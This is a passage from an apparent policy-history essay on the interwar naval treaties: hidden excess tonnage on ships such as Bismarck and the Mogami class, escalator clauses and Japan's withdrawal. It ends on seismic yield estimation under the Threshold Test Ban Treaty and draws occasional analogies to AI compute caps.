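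Fighting strength fell less than the number of ships scrapped implies, because the oldest ships were also the smallest. The oldest American ships made up about 31% of the finished fleet's tonnage. Ferris writes that Japan scrapped the least in both relative and absolute terms, but by number, Japan scrapped a slightly larger share of its finished ships than either of the other two countries.

Arguably, though, the governments were giving up ships they couldn't afford. The war had left Britain nearly bankrupt. Many Americans wanted to spend the money at home, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, and moderates in Japan feared the burden on its economy. Japan's economy was 18% the size of America's, by Naval Gazing's figures, so a limit of 60% of American tonnage was better than Japan could have expected from an arms race.

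This explains why the cuts were acceptable, but they still caused losses. The United States wrote off most of the $330 million it had already spent, and the ten-year building holiday badly damaged Britain's private battleship yards. Admiral David Beatty, one of the British delegates, had argued unsuccessfully for slower building instead.

Existing strength is therefore a better guide to how a cap is divided than to how high it is set. Hughes kept the three navies close to their existing relative strength while cutting all of them at once, so no government had to explain why it alone was scrapping ships. A compute ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which several AI models already exceed, would likewise require going below a level already reached. The founders of the missile regime did not have to cut their own arsenals, because their thresholds of 300 kilometres in range and 500 kilograms in payload restricted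 what other countries could buy.

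## Designing up to the tonnage limit, and exceeding it in secret

The Washington treaty limited warship tonnage, and navies soon found ways around the limits. They got more fighting power from each ton, much as AI developers under a compute ceiling would try to get more capability from each operation. They also built more of the types of ship for which the treaty set no total, and some navies built ships that weighed more than they admitted.

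### HMS *Nelson* and the saving of weight

Britain started work on the battleship *Nelson* in December 1922. Naval Gazing's *G3 and Nelson* describes the ship's designers as the first who had to meet a hard limit on displacement. The ship had to be about 10,000 tons lighter than the battlecruisers Britain had just cancelled, but carry the same number of 16-inch guns.

Much of the weight saving came from concentrating the armour. The designers put all three gun turrets close together in front of the bridge, so the thickest armour had to cover only the short stretch of hull that held the ammunition. The side armour was 14 inches thick there and 13 inches beside the engines and boilers. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the rest of the hull had no armour.

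The designers reasoned that an enemy firing from long range would score too few hits to flood both ends of the ship. This was a gamble, because calculations showed that *Nelson* would have almost no stability left if everything outside the armour flooded. American designers tried the same layout and found that it saved no weight under their own rules, which required armour along 60% of the waterline.

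*Nelson* was also slower than the cancelled ships, at 23 knots instead of 32. Her hull was a full deck taller than usual, which made it stiffer and allowed a lighter structure. The builders used stronger steel, made many interior fittings from aluminium, and covered the deck with fir instead of teak.

These weight savings brought her below the limit. MaritimeQuest's *HMS Nelson* lists her standard displacement as 33,950 tons, 1,050 less than the treaty allowed. This figure left out the water she could carry in a layer along the hull that helped to absorb the force of a torpedo. Standard displacement excluded fuel, and Britain argued that it also excluded this water because the ship did not normally carry it.

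The water weighed 2,870 tons. With it on board, *Nelson* would have displaced about 36,820 tons, 5% more than the limit. Britain tried to hide this reading of the rule, but most other navies worked it out.

Saving so much weight caused problems. When *Nelson*'s guns fired toward the stern, the blast damaged her light structure. Her turrets, which the designers had also tried to lighten, were unreliable at first, and even in the Second World War each gun usually fired only about once a minute.

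Later designers had better ways to save weight. Riveted steel plates have to overlap, while welded plates can meet edge to edge, so a welded hull needs less steel. Engines also became more powerful for their size. Japan's *Myoko* class cruisers of the 1920s needed 12 boilers to produce 130,000 horsepower, but the *Tone* class, about a decade later, produced 152,000 with eight. The *Mogami* class, which came between them and made heavy use of welding, turned out to have serious hull weaknesses.

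The United States read the treaty generously when it converted two unfinished battlecruisers into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. American designers couldn't make a good carrier within the 33,000-ton limit for conversions, so the United States decided that the 3,000-ton allowance for adding protection to old ships covered the new carriers too. The carriers displaced 36,000 tons, but Naval Gazing reports that the navy listed them at 33,000, with an asterisk, for almost their whole careers.

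Rebuilding could also shift the balance between fleets with equal tonnage. *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), a collection of historians' essays, describes how the United States and Japan greatly improved their old battleships within the treaty's rules, while Britain did not do the same. By the early 1930s many American officers thought their battle fleet was stronger than Britain's.

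### Cruisers and small carriers

The agreement set no limit on the number of cruisers, although Hughes claimed that it "ends, absolutely ends" the naval race. All five navies began to build "treaty cruisers" of about the maximum size, 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. According to a student essay published by StMU Research Scholars, this maximum size had in effect become the minimum.

Japan and France had the most to gain from building cruisers and submarines, which could make up for their smaller allowances of battleships. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, quotes the historian Sadao Asada, who found that the Japanese navy meant its heavy cruisers to be "substitutes" for battleships. Britain wanted more than twice the American cruiser strength, so the two largest navies remained rivals despite parity in battleships.

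Many of these cruisers were poorly balanced, because designers had trouble fitting 8-inch guns, high speed and thick armour into 10,000 tons. Two early French ones were "virtually unprotected", according to Weapons and Warfare. In 1931 London's *Daily Telegraph* called the British ones "a hybrid type born of political expediency" and reported that the navy would build no more. The story is preserved as *Royal Navy Cruisers* in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

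Cruisers were already growing before the treaty. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) describes an earlier race to build "bigger and better" cruisers with 6-inch guns, and says the battles of the First World War seemed to favour heavy, fast ships. Without the treaty, cruisers would probably have kept growing, perhaps past 10,000 tons. The treaty capped them at that size but gave navies a reason to build more of them.

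The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed much of this gap for the three largest navies. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) gives the new limits on heavy cruisers as 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. The treaty also limited the total tonnage of light cruisers, which had guns of up to 6.1 inches, but a single one could still weigh 10,000 tons.

Japan had already built or started its 12 heavy cruisers, so it turned to large light cruisers. Each of the four ships of the *Mogami* class carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest allowed on a light cruiser. From 1939, after Japan had left the treaties, its navy replaced each ship's guns with ten 8-inch guns, which made the ships heavy cruisers.

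The 1922 definition of an aircraft carrier left a similar gap. It covered only ships above 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count toward Japan's limit of 81,000 tons. In 1929 Japan started building one, the *Ryujo*, with a planned displacement of about 8,000 tons. Before the ship was finished, the London treaty redefined a carrier as any ship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement" (text reproduced in NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). The exemption had lasted only eight years, and it left Japan with a ship of an awkward size. The navy then added a second hangar on top of the first so that the ship could carry more aircraft, which made it top-heavy.

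### Declarations without inspection

The Washington treaty gave governments no right to board another navy's ships, visit its shipyards or take measurements, so the parties had to rely on one another's declarations. Under the text in Foreign Relations of the United States, a government had to report the dates on which it authorised each new capital ship or carrier, laid its keel and completed it. It also had to report the ship's standard displacement, length, beam and average draught at the start and end of construction.

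A government did not have to report its own cruisers, but if one of its shipyards built a cruiser for a country outside the treaty, the government had to tell the other parties the ship's displacement and dimensions. In 1930 the London treaty extended reporting to most smaller warships. Governments then had to declare each ship's displacement, dimensions and largest gun within a month of starting it and again within a month of completing it.

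Draught was the easiest of these figures to falsify because even a large excess weight changes it only slightly. *Nelson*'s 2,870 tons of protective water made her float only 23 inches lower, or about an inch for every 125 tons. A ship of her shape that exceeded the 35,000-ton limit by 10% would therefore float only about 28 inches lower than one at the limit. An observer on a quay would have had trouble seeing this, particularly as a warship's draught also varies with the fuel aboard.

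### How much the overweight ships exceeded their limits

Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty. The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors imposed in 1919, limited its replacement battleships to 10,000 tons, according to *Bismarck's Design* on the Battleship Bismarck Website. In 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could build a fleet 35% as large as its own if it followed the rules of the Washington and London treaties. *Bismarck* and her sister ship *Tirpitz* therefore came under the 35,000-ton limit through an agreement with Britain alone.

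The table compares declared and actual standard displacement. The figures are in treaty tons, except those for the *Mogami* class, which the source gives only in approximate "tons".

| Ships | Agreement | Limit | Declared | Actual | Excess over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's *Zara* class | Washington, 1922 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,326 to 11,712 | 13% to 17% |
| Japan's *Myoko* class | Washington, 1922 | 10,000 | 10,000 or less | 11,633 | 16% |
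| Japan's *Takao* class | Washington, 1922 | 10,000 | 10,000 or less | 11,350 | 14% |
| Japan's *Mogami* class | Washington, 1922, and London, 1930 | 10,000 | 8,500 | about 11,000 | 10% |
| Germany's *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* | Anglo-German, 1935 | 35,000 | 35,000 | 41,500 to 43,300 | 19% to 24% |

The four *Mogami*-class cruisers exceeded their declared weight by much more than they exceeded the limit on a single ship. Each was about 2,500 tons heavier than Japan admitted, so Japan concealed some 10,000 tons that should have counted against its light-cruiser allowance of 100,450 tons. Naval Gazing calls them probably the worst violators of the treaty's tonnage limit.

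The range for the German ships comes from two sources. An American intelligence card, the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Tirpitz* (1942), gives 41,500 tons for *Tirpitz*, while the Battleship Bismarck Website gives 43,978 metric tons, or about 43,300 treaty tons, for *Bismarck*.

Not every overweight ship was a deliberate violation. The *Takao*'s designers had aimed for less than 10,000 tons, so some of the excess may have been added unintentionally during construction. Nearly all the battleships designed under treaty limits in the 1930s were over those limits when finished, but by then the Second World War had started and the limits had lapsed. Britain's *King George V*, which had the same 35,000-ton limit as *Bismarck*, was about 9% over it.

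*Bismarck* was different because the German navy planned the excess from the beginning. According to Weapons and Warfare, the navy's commander, Admiral Erich Raeder, told the designers to aim for 45,000 tons. In July 1936 Germany reported to Britain a displacement of 35,000 tons, a beam of 118 feet and a draught of only 26 feet.

The head of British warship design misread the clue in the declared draught. He thought such a broad, shallow ship was suited to the Baltic and a war against the Soviet Union, and some senior officers agreed. People publicly questioned the ship's true size only after the British sank *Bismarck* in May 1941. An officer who had watched her sink told the Daily Express (1941) that she looked "nearer 50,000 tons", which was too high. A newspaper report from that September, held by the National Library of New Zealand, objected that nobody could judge a ship's displacement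 precisely from its appearance at sea.

Germany's earlier *Deutschland* class, the "pocket battleships", also exceeded its limit of 10,000 tons, though published figures disagree about by how much. The press accepted the official weight. When Germany launched the third ship in 1934, a report in Papers Past described her as within the Versailles limits but able to destroy much larger warships.

British officials did catch one Italian cruiser, by accident. In August 1936, an explosion in the *Gorizia*'s aviation fuel tank forced her into the British base at Gibraltar for repairs, according to Destinations Journey's *Italian Heavy Cruiser Gorizia*. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, adds that British officials examined her there and concluded that she weighed more than 10,000 tons, but made no formal complaint. By then she had been in service for more than four years and the treaty had only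 four months left to run, too late for a protest to achieve much.

### What the cheating gained and what the treaty saved

The 18 ships in the table exceeded their limits by a combined 34,000 to 39,000 tons, about the weight of one large battleship. Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) reports that the treaty eliminated 771,000 tons of existing and unfinished capital ships for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan. The secret excess was about 2% of the tonnage these three navies gave up.

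The extra weight could still matter in a fight between two cruisers. The *Zara* had side armour 5.9 inches thick, while the first American treaty cruiser, the *Pensacola*, had between 2.5 and 4 inches. But the *Pensacola* weighed only 9,100 tons, 900 less than the treaty allowed, and this unused allowance accounts for a large part of the difference in weight between the two ships.

Cheating didn't change the balance between fleets much, because a navy could hide extra weight but not extra battleships. Naval Gazing argues that the limits were useful even when a navy broke them, since it was better to face a 12,000-ton cruiser that was supposed to weigh 10,000 than a 20,000-ton one with 10-inch guns. *Bismarck* was the most overweight ship in the table, but Britain could still send enough ships to sink her, including *Nelson*'s sister ship *Rodney*, which was built to the 1922 limit.

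Historians disagree more about what would have happened without the treaty. Costlow argues that the treaty mostly ratified cuts governments had already decided on. Britain was budgeting on the assumption that it would fight no major war for ten years, and even Admiral Kato, who had designed Japan's building programme, saw "no chance" of completing it.

Maurer disagrees in a chapter of the collection by Goldstein and Maurer. He thinks an agreement to let all three navies keep building was much more likely than the deep cuts Hughes obtained. The British Admiralty expected that without a treaty, by 1928 Britain would finish 13 capital ships of the newest generation, the United States would have 24 modern ones, and Japan would complete its planned 16. Under the treaty, the three countries had a total of eight ships of the newest generation.

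The Admiralty had a reason to predict large foreign fleets, and parliaments might have refused to pay for some of these ships. But Maurer estimates that the United States could have finished three of them within 18 months, and Japan had scheduled two for completion in 1922. He argues that after another year of work, governments would have found it much harder to scrap them. The treaty therefore probably prevented at least part of a real race, though nobody can reliably estimate how much money it saved.

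The treaty's restraint on battleships also lasted. Apart from *Nelson* and *Rodney*, the five parties began no new battleships during the ten-year building holiday, and the three largest navies extended the holiday in 1930. Maurer credits the treaties with holding off a new generation of giant battleships for 15 years, until Japan began the *Yamato* class. He also points out that the navies kept their older ships and gave up their newest, the opposite of what arms control theorists usually expect.

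Critics reply that the competition moved to other types of ship. Maurer discusses an analogy with price controls, which hold down prices without removing the causes of inflation. Michael Krepon, writing for Arms Control Wonk, calls the holiday "a fiction" because navies turned to heavy cruisers and submarines. This is too strong, since the holiday applied only to capital ships and the parties observed it. A 10,000-ton cruiser weighed less than a quarter as much as many of the cancelled capital ships. Maurer judges that the cruiser race was much less expensive and provocative than a battleship race would have been.

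The historian Hedley Bull pointed to a more serious side effect, as the foreword to the same collection notes. Limits on battleships encouraged navies to work on aircraft carriers and submarines, which both proved more dangerous than battleships in the next war. The treaty limited carriers too, but its totals left navies plenty of room to build and experiment.

The treaty's effect on American and British readiness for that war is also in dispute. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation at London in 1930, later wrote that Congress and the president, not the treaty, had held back shipbuilding. The limit did not directly restrain the American fleet, which was well below its permitted strength. In 1936 the navy did not plan to reach that strength until 1942.

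But Costlow argues that the treaty restrained these navies indirectly. Congress hesitated to pay for new ships in case the next agreement required the navy to scrap them, and the British Admiralty found it hard to ask for more carriers while politicians were hoping for further cuts. Maurer places the mistake later, in the 1930s, when Britain and the United States tried to preserve the limits instead of rearming when Japan refused to accept them.

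## Escalator clauses, renegotiation and withdrawal in the naval treaties

Japan ended the Washington treaty lawfully, by giving notice two days before the deadline. The treaty's rules for changing a limit or leaving the agreement therefore mattered to its fate at least as much as the cruisers that exceeded its weight limit. The London treaties of 1930 and 1936, by contrast, let a government exceed some limits without ending the treaty, and historians and diplomats have had reason to ask whether this saved the system or helped end it.

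### Amendment, suspension and notice in 1922

The Washington treaty (reproduced in full in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy*, 1922) gave a government three ways to escape a limit. Under Article XXI, it could call a conference if it believed that "any change of circumstances" had materially affected its naval security. The other parties had to meet, but any amendment required mutual agreement.

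Under Article XXII of the Washington Naval Treaty, a party at war could suspend almost all its obligations until the fighting stopped. The others then had to consult, and if they couldn't agree on temporary changes, any of them could suspend its obligations too.

Finally, a party could end the treaty. Article XXIII kept it in force until at least 31 December 1936, and a party that wanted it to end on that date had to give two years' notice. Otherwise, it would continue until two years after a party gave notice. One party's notice ended the treaty for all five, so no government could leave while its rivals stayed bound. Notice also obliged all five to meet within a year, which gave them one more chance to negotiate.

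The negotiators had expected technology to change, so Article XXI required the United States to arrange a conference as soon as possible after the treaty had been in force for eight years (after August 1931) to consider what changes technical and scientific developments might require. The parties had to discuss changes but did not have to accept any. In peacetime, then, one government could end the treaty on its own but needed the other parties' agreement to raise its own limit.

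### From Geneva to London

The race to build cruisers made governments unwilling to wait until 1931. President Calvin Coolidge called a conference at Geneva in June 1927 to limit the smaller warships. France and Italy stayed away, and on 4 August the American, British and Japanese delegations gave up without an agreement.

The Spectator (1927), a British weekly, blamed the Americans for refusing to "move one inch" from a formula based on total tonnage, which ignored Britain's need for many small cruisers to patrol its empire. *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference*, a later historical study, traces the same deadlock to the Americans' inability to get concessions from Britain. The study adds that the governments blamed their technical specialists and decided that the specialists should only advise at future conferences.

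The treaty signed by the five powers in London on 22 April 1930 dealt with the problem by setting separate limits for heavy and light cruisers. The limits below come from the treaty text on NavWeaps, and the totals and percentages are calculated from them.

| Tons of standard displacement | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
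| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

The treaty gave the United States more heavy cruisers and Britain more light ones, and it set a rate of exchange between the two types. The United States could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each of its last three heavy cruisers. Such an exact figure makes sense because, if the United States had used the option all three times, it would have had 338,998 tons of cruisers, two tons less than Britain.

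Japan did better than in 1922. It received equality in submarines and, across all these ships, almost exactly the 70% ratio that its navy had wanted for battleships. Its ratio in heavy cruisers was only 60%, but the United States agreed to finish no more than 16 of its 18 before the treaty expired, while Japan had 12.

France and Italy accepted only part of the treaty. They agreed to the wider definition of an aircraft carrier, a limit on the size of submarines, and the longer pause in battleship building, though they could still start the battleships they had been entitled to begin in 1927 and 1929. The totals in the table were in Part III, which applied only to the other three powers, so France and Italy could still build as many cruisers and submarines as they liked.

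### The first escalator clause

This left Britain bound by a limit that two of its European neighbours had not accepted. Article 21 addressed this problem. Any of the three Part III powers could invoke the article if it judged that new building by a state outside Part III had materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two how much more tonnage it needed, in which categories, and why, but it could make the increase without their permission.

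Under the escalator clause of the 1930 London Naval Treaty, if Britain, Japan or the United States exceeded its limits in response to shipbuilding by a country not bound by them, the other two could make a proportionate increase in the same categories, and all three had to consult promptly. The clause therefore protected the ratios while letting the totals rise. If Britain responded to a French submarine programme by building more submarines, Japan could build more too, although France was no threat to Japan.

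Article 21 did not cover battleships or aircraft carriers, which remained under the rules of 1922. A party also could not invoke it against another Part III power that stayed within its own allowance. Japan's grievance, which eventually broke the system, was with the ratios themselves, so the article could not address it.

### Japan's notice and the common upper limit

The United States received Japan's notice on 29 December 1934, according to *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* (Hull, 1934). Secretary of State Cordell Hull expressed regret but acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. If Japan had waited until January, the treaty would have continued into 1937.

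Ambassador Hirosi Saito explained Japan's decision in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, a note that came with the notice. Japan wanted to discontinue the ratios and to abolish, or limit as far as possible, "aggressive war vessels". To keep the negotiations friendly, it had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none agreed. Saito denied that Japan planned to enlarge its navy and said it hoped for a new treaty.

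The rules required another conference, which began in London in December 1935. Japan proposed a "common upper limit", a single maximum for all the major fleets. Norman Davis, who signed the resulting treaty for the United States, said in a May 1936 statement (reproduced by ibiblio) that this would have changed the ratio from 5:5:3 to 5:5:5 or 3:3:3. He argued that Japan already had equal security, and that equal fleets would make Japan superior because the other powers had more to defend.

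Davis's point followed from geography, since Britain and the United States had to divide their fleets between oceans while Japan could keep its own at home. But a Japanese government could reply, with some justice, that by this argument the United States could threaten Japan's waters while Japan could not threaten American waters. The 1922 bargain had dealt with this by combining the ratio with a freeze on Pacific bases. By 1936 Japan wanted equal tonnage, and the other powers thought they would be giving up the whole bargain for nothing in return.

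On 15 January 1936, Admiral Nagano presented the proposal again, the other delegations explained their objections, and Japan withdrew. According to the wire report in Papers Past's *Impasse Reached*, the committee planned to carry on with other business the next day. American newspapers were equally calm. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes the *Los Angeles Times*, "So now for a naval race!", and explains that British and American leaders expected to win such a race.

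### Using the clause in the treaty's last months

The 1930 limits remained in force until the end of 1936. The totals were maximums "not to be exceeded on 31 December 1936", the day the treaty itself expired. Each navy had to stay within them when it planned new ships, but it could keep surplus old ones until that date. War seemed more likely by 1936, when all three governments had serviceable ships to scrap.

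Britain acted first, announcing in July that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit, exceeding it by 27%. The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) reports that the United States "very reluctantly" decided to do the same, and that Japan said it would keep surplus destroyers and submarines. The newspaper pointed out that none of these decisions conflicted with the treaty.

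Japan's submarines posed a legal difficulty, though. Britain had raised its limit for destroyers, and Article 21 allowed the other parties to respond only in the same category. Japan wanted to keep 15,598 tons of old submarines, which would put it about 30% over its submarine allowance. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State* reports that British officials were not very alarmed by the extra boats. The Americans cared more about the procedure. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records that the State Department told a Japanese diplomat that his government could be "the sole judge" of its security needs, but had to invoke Article 21 in its own right because the treaty offered no other way to raise a limit.

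Japan agreed but maintained that its earlier position had been correct. It gave formal notice on 28 December (Evening Post, *Escalator Clause*, 1936), three days before the limits expired.

Britain also wanted to keep five old cruisers. Sir Samuel Hoare, the minister for the navy, told Parliament that he had consulted the other two governments first, and Winston Churchill congratulated him (Hansard, 1936). Japan responded by keeping one old cruiser, the 3,120-ton *Tsushima*, and Saito named the five British ships in the letter announcing this.

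Hoare justified the decision by "the deterioration of the general international situation", although Article 21 required new building by an outside power. Japan's reasons were just as general, and nobody objected. A clause that lets each government judge its own security is hard to limit to its stated grounds, particularly when all the parties want to use it.

### Limits on ships instead of fleets

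The United States, France and the British Empire signed a new treaty on 25 March 1936. They could not agree on fleet totals without Japan, so the treaty set none. Each party could build as many ships as it wanted, provided that each ship stayed within limits on size and guns. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, kept the 35,000-ton limit for capital ships, cut the limit for aircraft carriers from 27,000 tons to 23,000, and limited submarines to 2,000 tons.

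The drafters had learned from the "treaty cruisers" and barred navies until 1943 from starting another heavy cruiser, a light cruiser above 8,000 tons, or a capital ship below 17,500 tons. The last rule left a gap in size between cruisers and battleships, so that a navy could not begin a new race by building a ship slightly larger than a cruiser.

They also replaced after-the-fact declarations with advance notice. Early each year, every party had to tell the others which ships it planned to build. At least four months before laying a ship's keel, it had to report her displacement, dimensions, speed, horsepower and guns. If it made an important change to the design before then, the four months began again. Rivals would learn about a ship while they still had time to object or design a response. The treaty gave them no right to inspect her, so a government could still lie, as Germany soon did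 about *Bismarck*.

Germany had come into the system through a 1935 agreement with Britain that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British fleet, so Germany's allowance would rise whenever Britain added ships. A second agreement, in July 1937, applied rules like those of the 1936 treaty to individual German ships, and Britain made a similar one with the Soviet Union. These agreements extended limits to some countries outside the treaty, but in making them Britain accepted German rearmament beyond what the Treaty of Versailles allowed. Hitler renounced the 35% limit in April 1939.

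The 1936 treaty was to last until the end of 1942 and had no procedure for leaving early, but it had several escape clauses. A party could build larger cruisers if anyone else's cruiser programme threatened its security, and it could suspend the rules in wartime. Article 25 covered the case that most worried the signatories, a non-party building a ship above the limits. Any signatory could then announce how far it intended to exceed the limits itself. The parties had to consult and try to keep the departures small, but after three months each was free to proceed as it chose unless they had agreed otherwise.

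### From 14 inches to 16

The treaty reduced the largest battleship gun from 16 inches to 14, but only if every party to the Washington treaty agreed to the change by 1 April 1937. Otherwise the limit would go back to 16 inches. A 16-inch shell is about 50% heavier than a 14-inch shell of the same shape, so a navy that kept to 14 inches while others did not would have been at a disadvantage.

Early in 1937, only Japan was still refusing the 14-inch gun limit. Hull described Britain's plan to persuade it in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. Italy, Germany, the Soviet Union and several smaller navies had accepted the limit, with an exception for two Soviet ships. The British ambassador would ask Japan to accept it too, and to do nothing that would make others invoke the escalator clause "and so bring the whole Treaty system to the ground".

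Japan refused on 27 March, five days before the deadline. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, confirmed this in the House of Commons. When a member suggested that the treaty was now practically worthless, Eden replied, "I would not at all assume that" (Hansard, 1937).

Acting early put Britain at a disadvantage. It had designed its first new battleships to the lower limit, and Navy General Board, a naval history website, attributes the 14-inch guns of *King George V* and *Prince of Wales* to the treaty. The default to 16 inches protected countries that had waited, but not Britain, which had already ordered its guns.

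### From 35,000 tons to 45,000

Japan also refused to describe the ships it was building. According to a U.S. State Department telegram, its navy minister had told politicians in December 1936 that publishing future plans would impair security. By early 1938 there were what Eden called "persistent and cumulative reports" (Hansard, 1938) that Japan was building or intended to build ships above the limits. One member of Parliament mentioned battleships of 43,000 tons.

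On 5 February, Britain, France and the United States each asked Japan for assurances that the reports were false, and warned that they would otherwise resume their freedom of action. A week later Japan declined to provide the information or to discuss future limits, according to Hansard (1938).

Article 25 applied only if a non-party had actually authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits. A refusal was not evidence of such a ship, and Hull admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938) that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of one. The American navy wanted to use the article anyway, but Davis, according to a U.S. State Department memorandum, thought the government could not certify that such ships existed. He preferred Article 26, which required only a change of circumstances. By its terms, however, that article released a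 party from its announced building programme, not from the limits on size.

There was a last attempt to avoid the choice. The Japanese ambassador in London asked privately what assurances would be enough. According to *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, the answer was a statement that Japan had no ships outside the limits and no present intention of building any, the maximum tonnage and gun size in each category, and a warning if its plans changed. Britain was willing to keep the figures secret, but the attempt failed.

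Hull then proposed a formula in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, under which Japan's refusal left the parties "no alternative" but to accept the reports. This treated silence as grounds for action, a loose reading of a clause that required an actual ship. Japan had in fact begun the *Yamato* class, whose ships were much larger than even the rumours suggested.

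The three governments still had to decide what would replace 35,000 tons. The United States at first wanted no limit. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* reports that in the April talks the British insisted that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. The French feared that without a limit the continental navies would start a race, which might spread to smaller ships. By May, the Americans had accepted a limit in principle, but Hull wrote that 45,000 tons was the lowest figure they could accept and that the alternative was "complete freedom".

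The three signed a protocol on 30 June 1938 that raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Duff Cooper, now the minister for the navy, told Parliament that Britain had wanted a lower figure and would build no battleship above 40,000 tons for the present (Hansard, 1938). Germany signed a matching protocol with Britain the same day, and the Soviet Union followed on 6 July. Italy joined in December (FCDO, *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938).

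### Whether the escape clauses prolonged the limits

The main argument for the escalator clauses is what governments would have done without them. In 1938, Britain and the United States were not going to build 35,000-ton battleships against larger Japanese ones. Without Article 25, they would have had to break or abandon the treaty, and the limits on carriers, cruisers and submarines would probably have gone too. Instead, they raised the battleship limit, kept the other limits, and got Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union to agree to the change. Flexible rules can also keep governments in the habit of explaining their decisions to one another. In 1936, Japan followed the procedure for keeping some old submarines even though it had already given notice to end the Washington treaty.

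The argument against escalator clauses is that they let the least restrained state set the limit for everyone. Japan had not signed the 1936 treaty, yet its refusals decided the size of the guns and then the size of the ships that the treaty allowed, without Japan having to reveal that it had exceeded the limits. The bargaining that followed favoured whichever signatory wanted the most, so the new limit was the lowest the United States would accept rather than the one Britain preferred. One departure also invited others, as when an extra 40,000 tons of British destroyers led to extra American destroyers and Japanese submarines. French diplomats warned in March 1938 about "the consequences which the first departure" would have, and the British had feared the same in 1937.

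The order of events supports the defenders of the escalator clauses. Japan gave notice in 1934 and left the talks in January 1936, before anyone had used one, so the clauses did not cause its departure. It left over a ratio that Article 21 was designed to preserve, and no version of the clauses acceptable to the United States could have persuaded it to stay. The clauses later helped the remaining powers maintain a weaker agreement. It is hard to tell how much the 45,000-ton limit restrained anyone, because war broke out in Europe 14 months after the protocol.

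The critics have a stronger case about why the clauses were necessary. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation*, concludes that the breakdown exposed the weakness of a system that was "neither geographically nor technically comprehensive". Each escalator clause was a response to states outside the limits: France and Italy in 1930, and Japan in 1936. The clauses compensated members for what outsiders might build, but only by letting the members build more too.

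## Measuring explosive yield and judging compliance

The United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's tests under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, whereas the naval powers had declared the weights of their own ships and had few ways to check their rivals' figures. Neither government could hide an explosion near the 150-kiloton limit, but they disagreed over how many kilotons a given amount of shaking represented. Through much of the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, though several technical reviews found the evidence consistent with compliance.

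### From a seismogram to a yield

An explosion underground pushes outward on the rock around it and sends out compression waves, which travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air. Seismologists call them P waves, for "primary", because they usually reach a recording station first. To get a magnitude from a recording, they use this formula:

m_b = log(A_max / T) + C

A_max is the peak-to-trough height of the largest wave in the first few seconds, in nanometres (billionths of a metre) of ground movement. T is the time one cycle of the wave takes, typically 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. C corrects for the distance between the explosion and the station. The logarithm is to base 10, so a wave ten times as high adds one to the magnitude.

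A magnitude estimate from a single station can be badly wrong, because rock layers focus the waves toward some places and away from others. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, puts the typical scatter (the standard deviation) at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. Analysts reduce it to between 0.1 and 0.15 by correcting for the known peculiarities of each station, and then average the results from many stations.

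The second step converts the average magnitude, M, into a yield:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants that analysts estimate from explosions of known yield. The United States used its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. It kept its official constants secret, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), a government geophysicist and a defence analyst, point out that it had published the yields of enough Nevada tests for outsiders to estimate the relationship accurately. Outsiders could therefore check the government's conclusions about Soviet tests.

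### The correction for Soviet rock

The last term in the formula, the bias correction, caused most of the difficulty. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and transmits the waves well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan than in Nevada.

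Seismologists have since learned the yields of many tests at both sites. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives these formulas, from work by the seismologist Adushkin:

Nevada: m_b = 3.87 + 0.86 log q

East Kazakhstan: m_b = 4.45 + 0.77 log q

The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so a 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.77 × 2.176, or 6.126. If an analyst applies the Nevada formula to that magnitude without a correction, log q = (6.126 − 3.87) / 0.86 = 2.623, and the estimated yield q is about 420 kilotons, nearly three times the limit, even though the test was legal.

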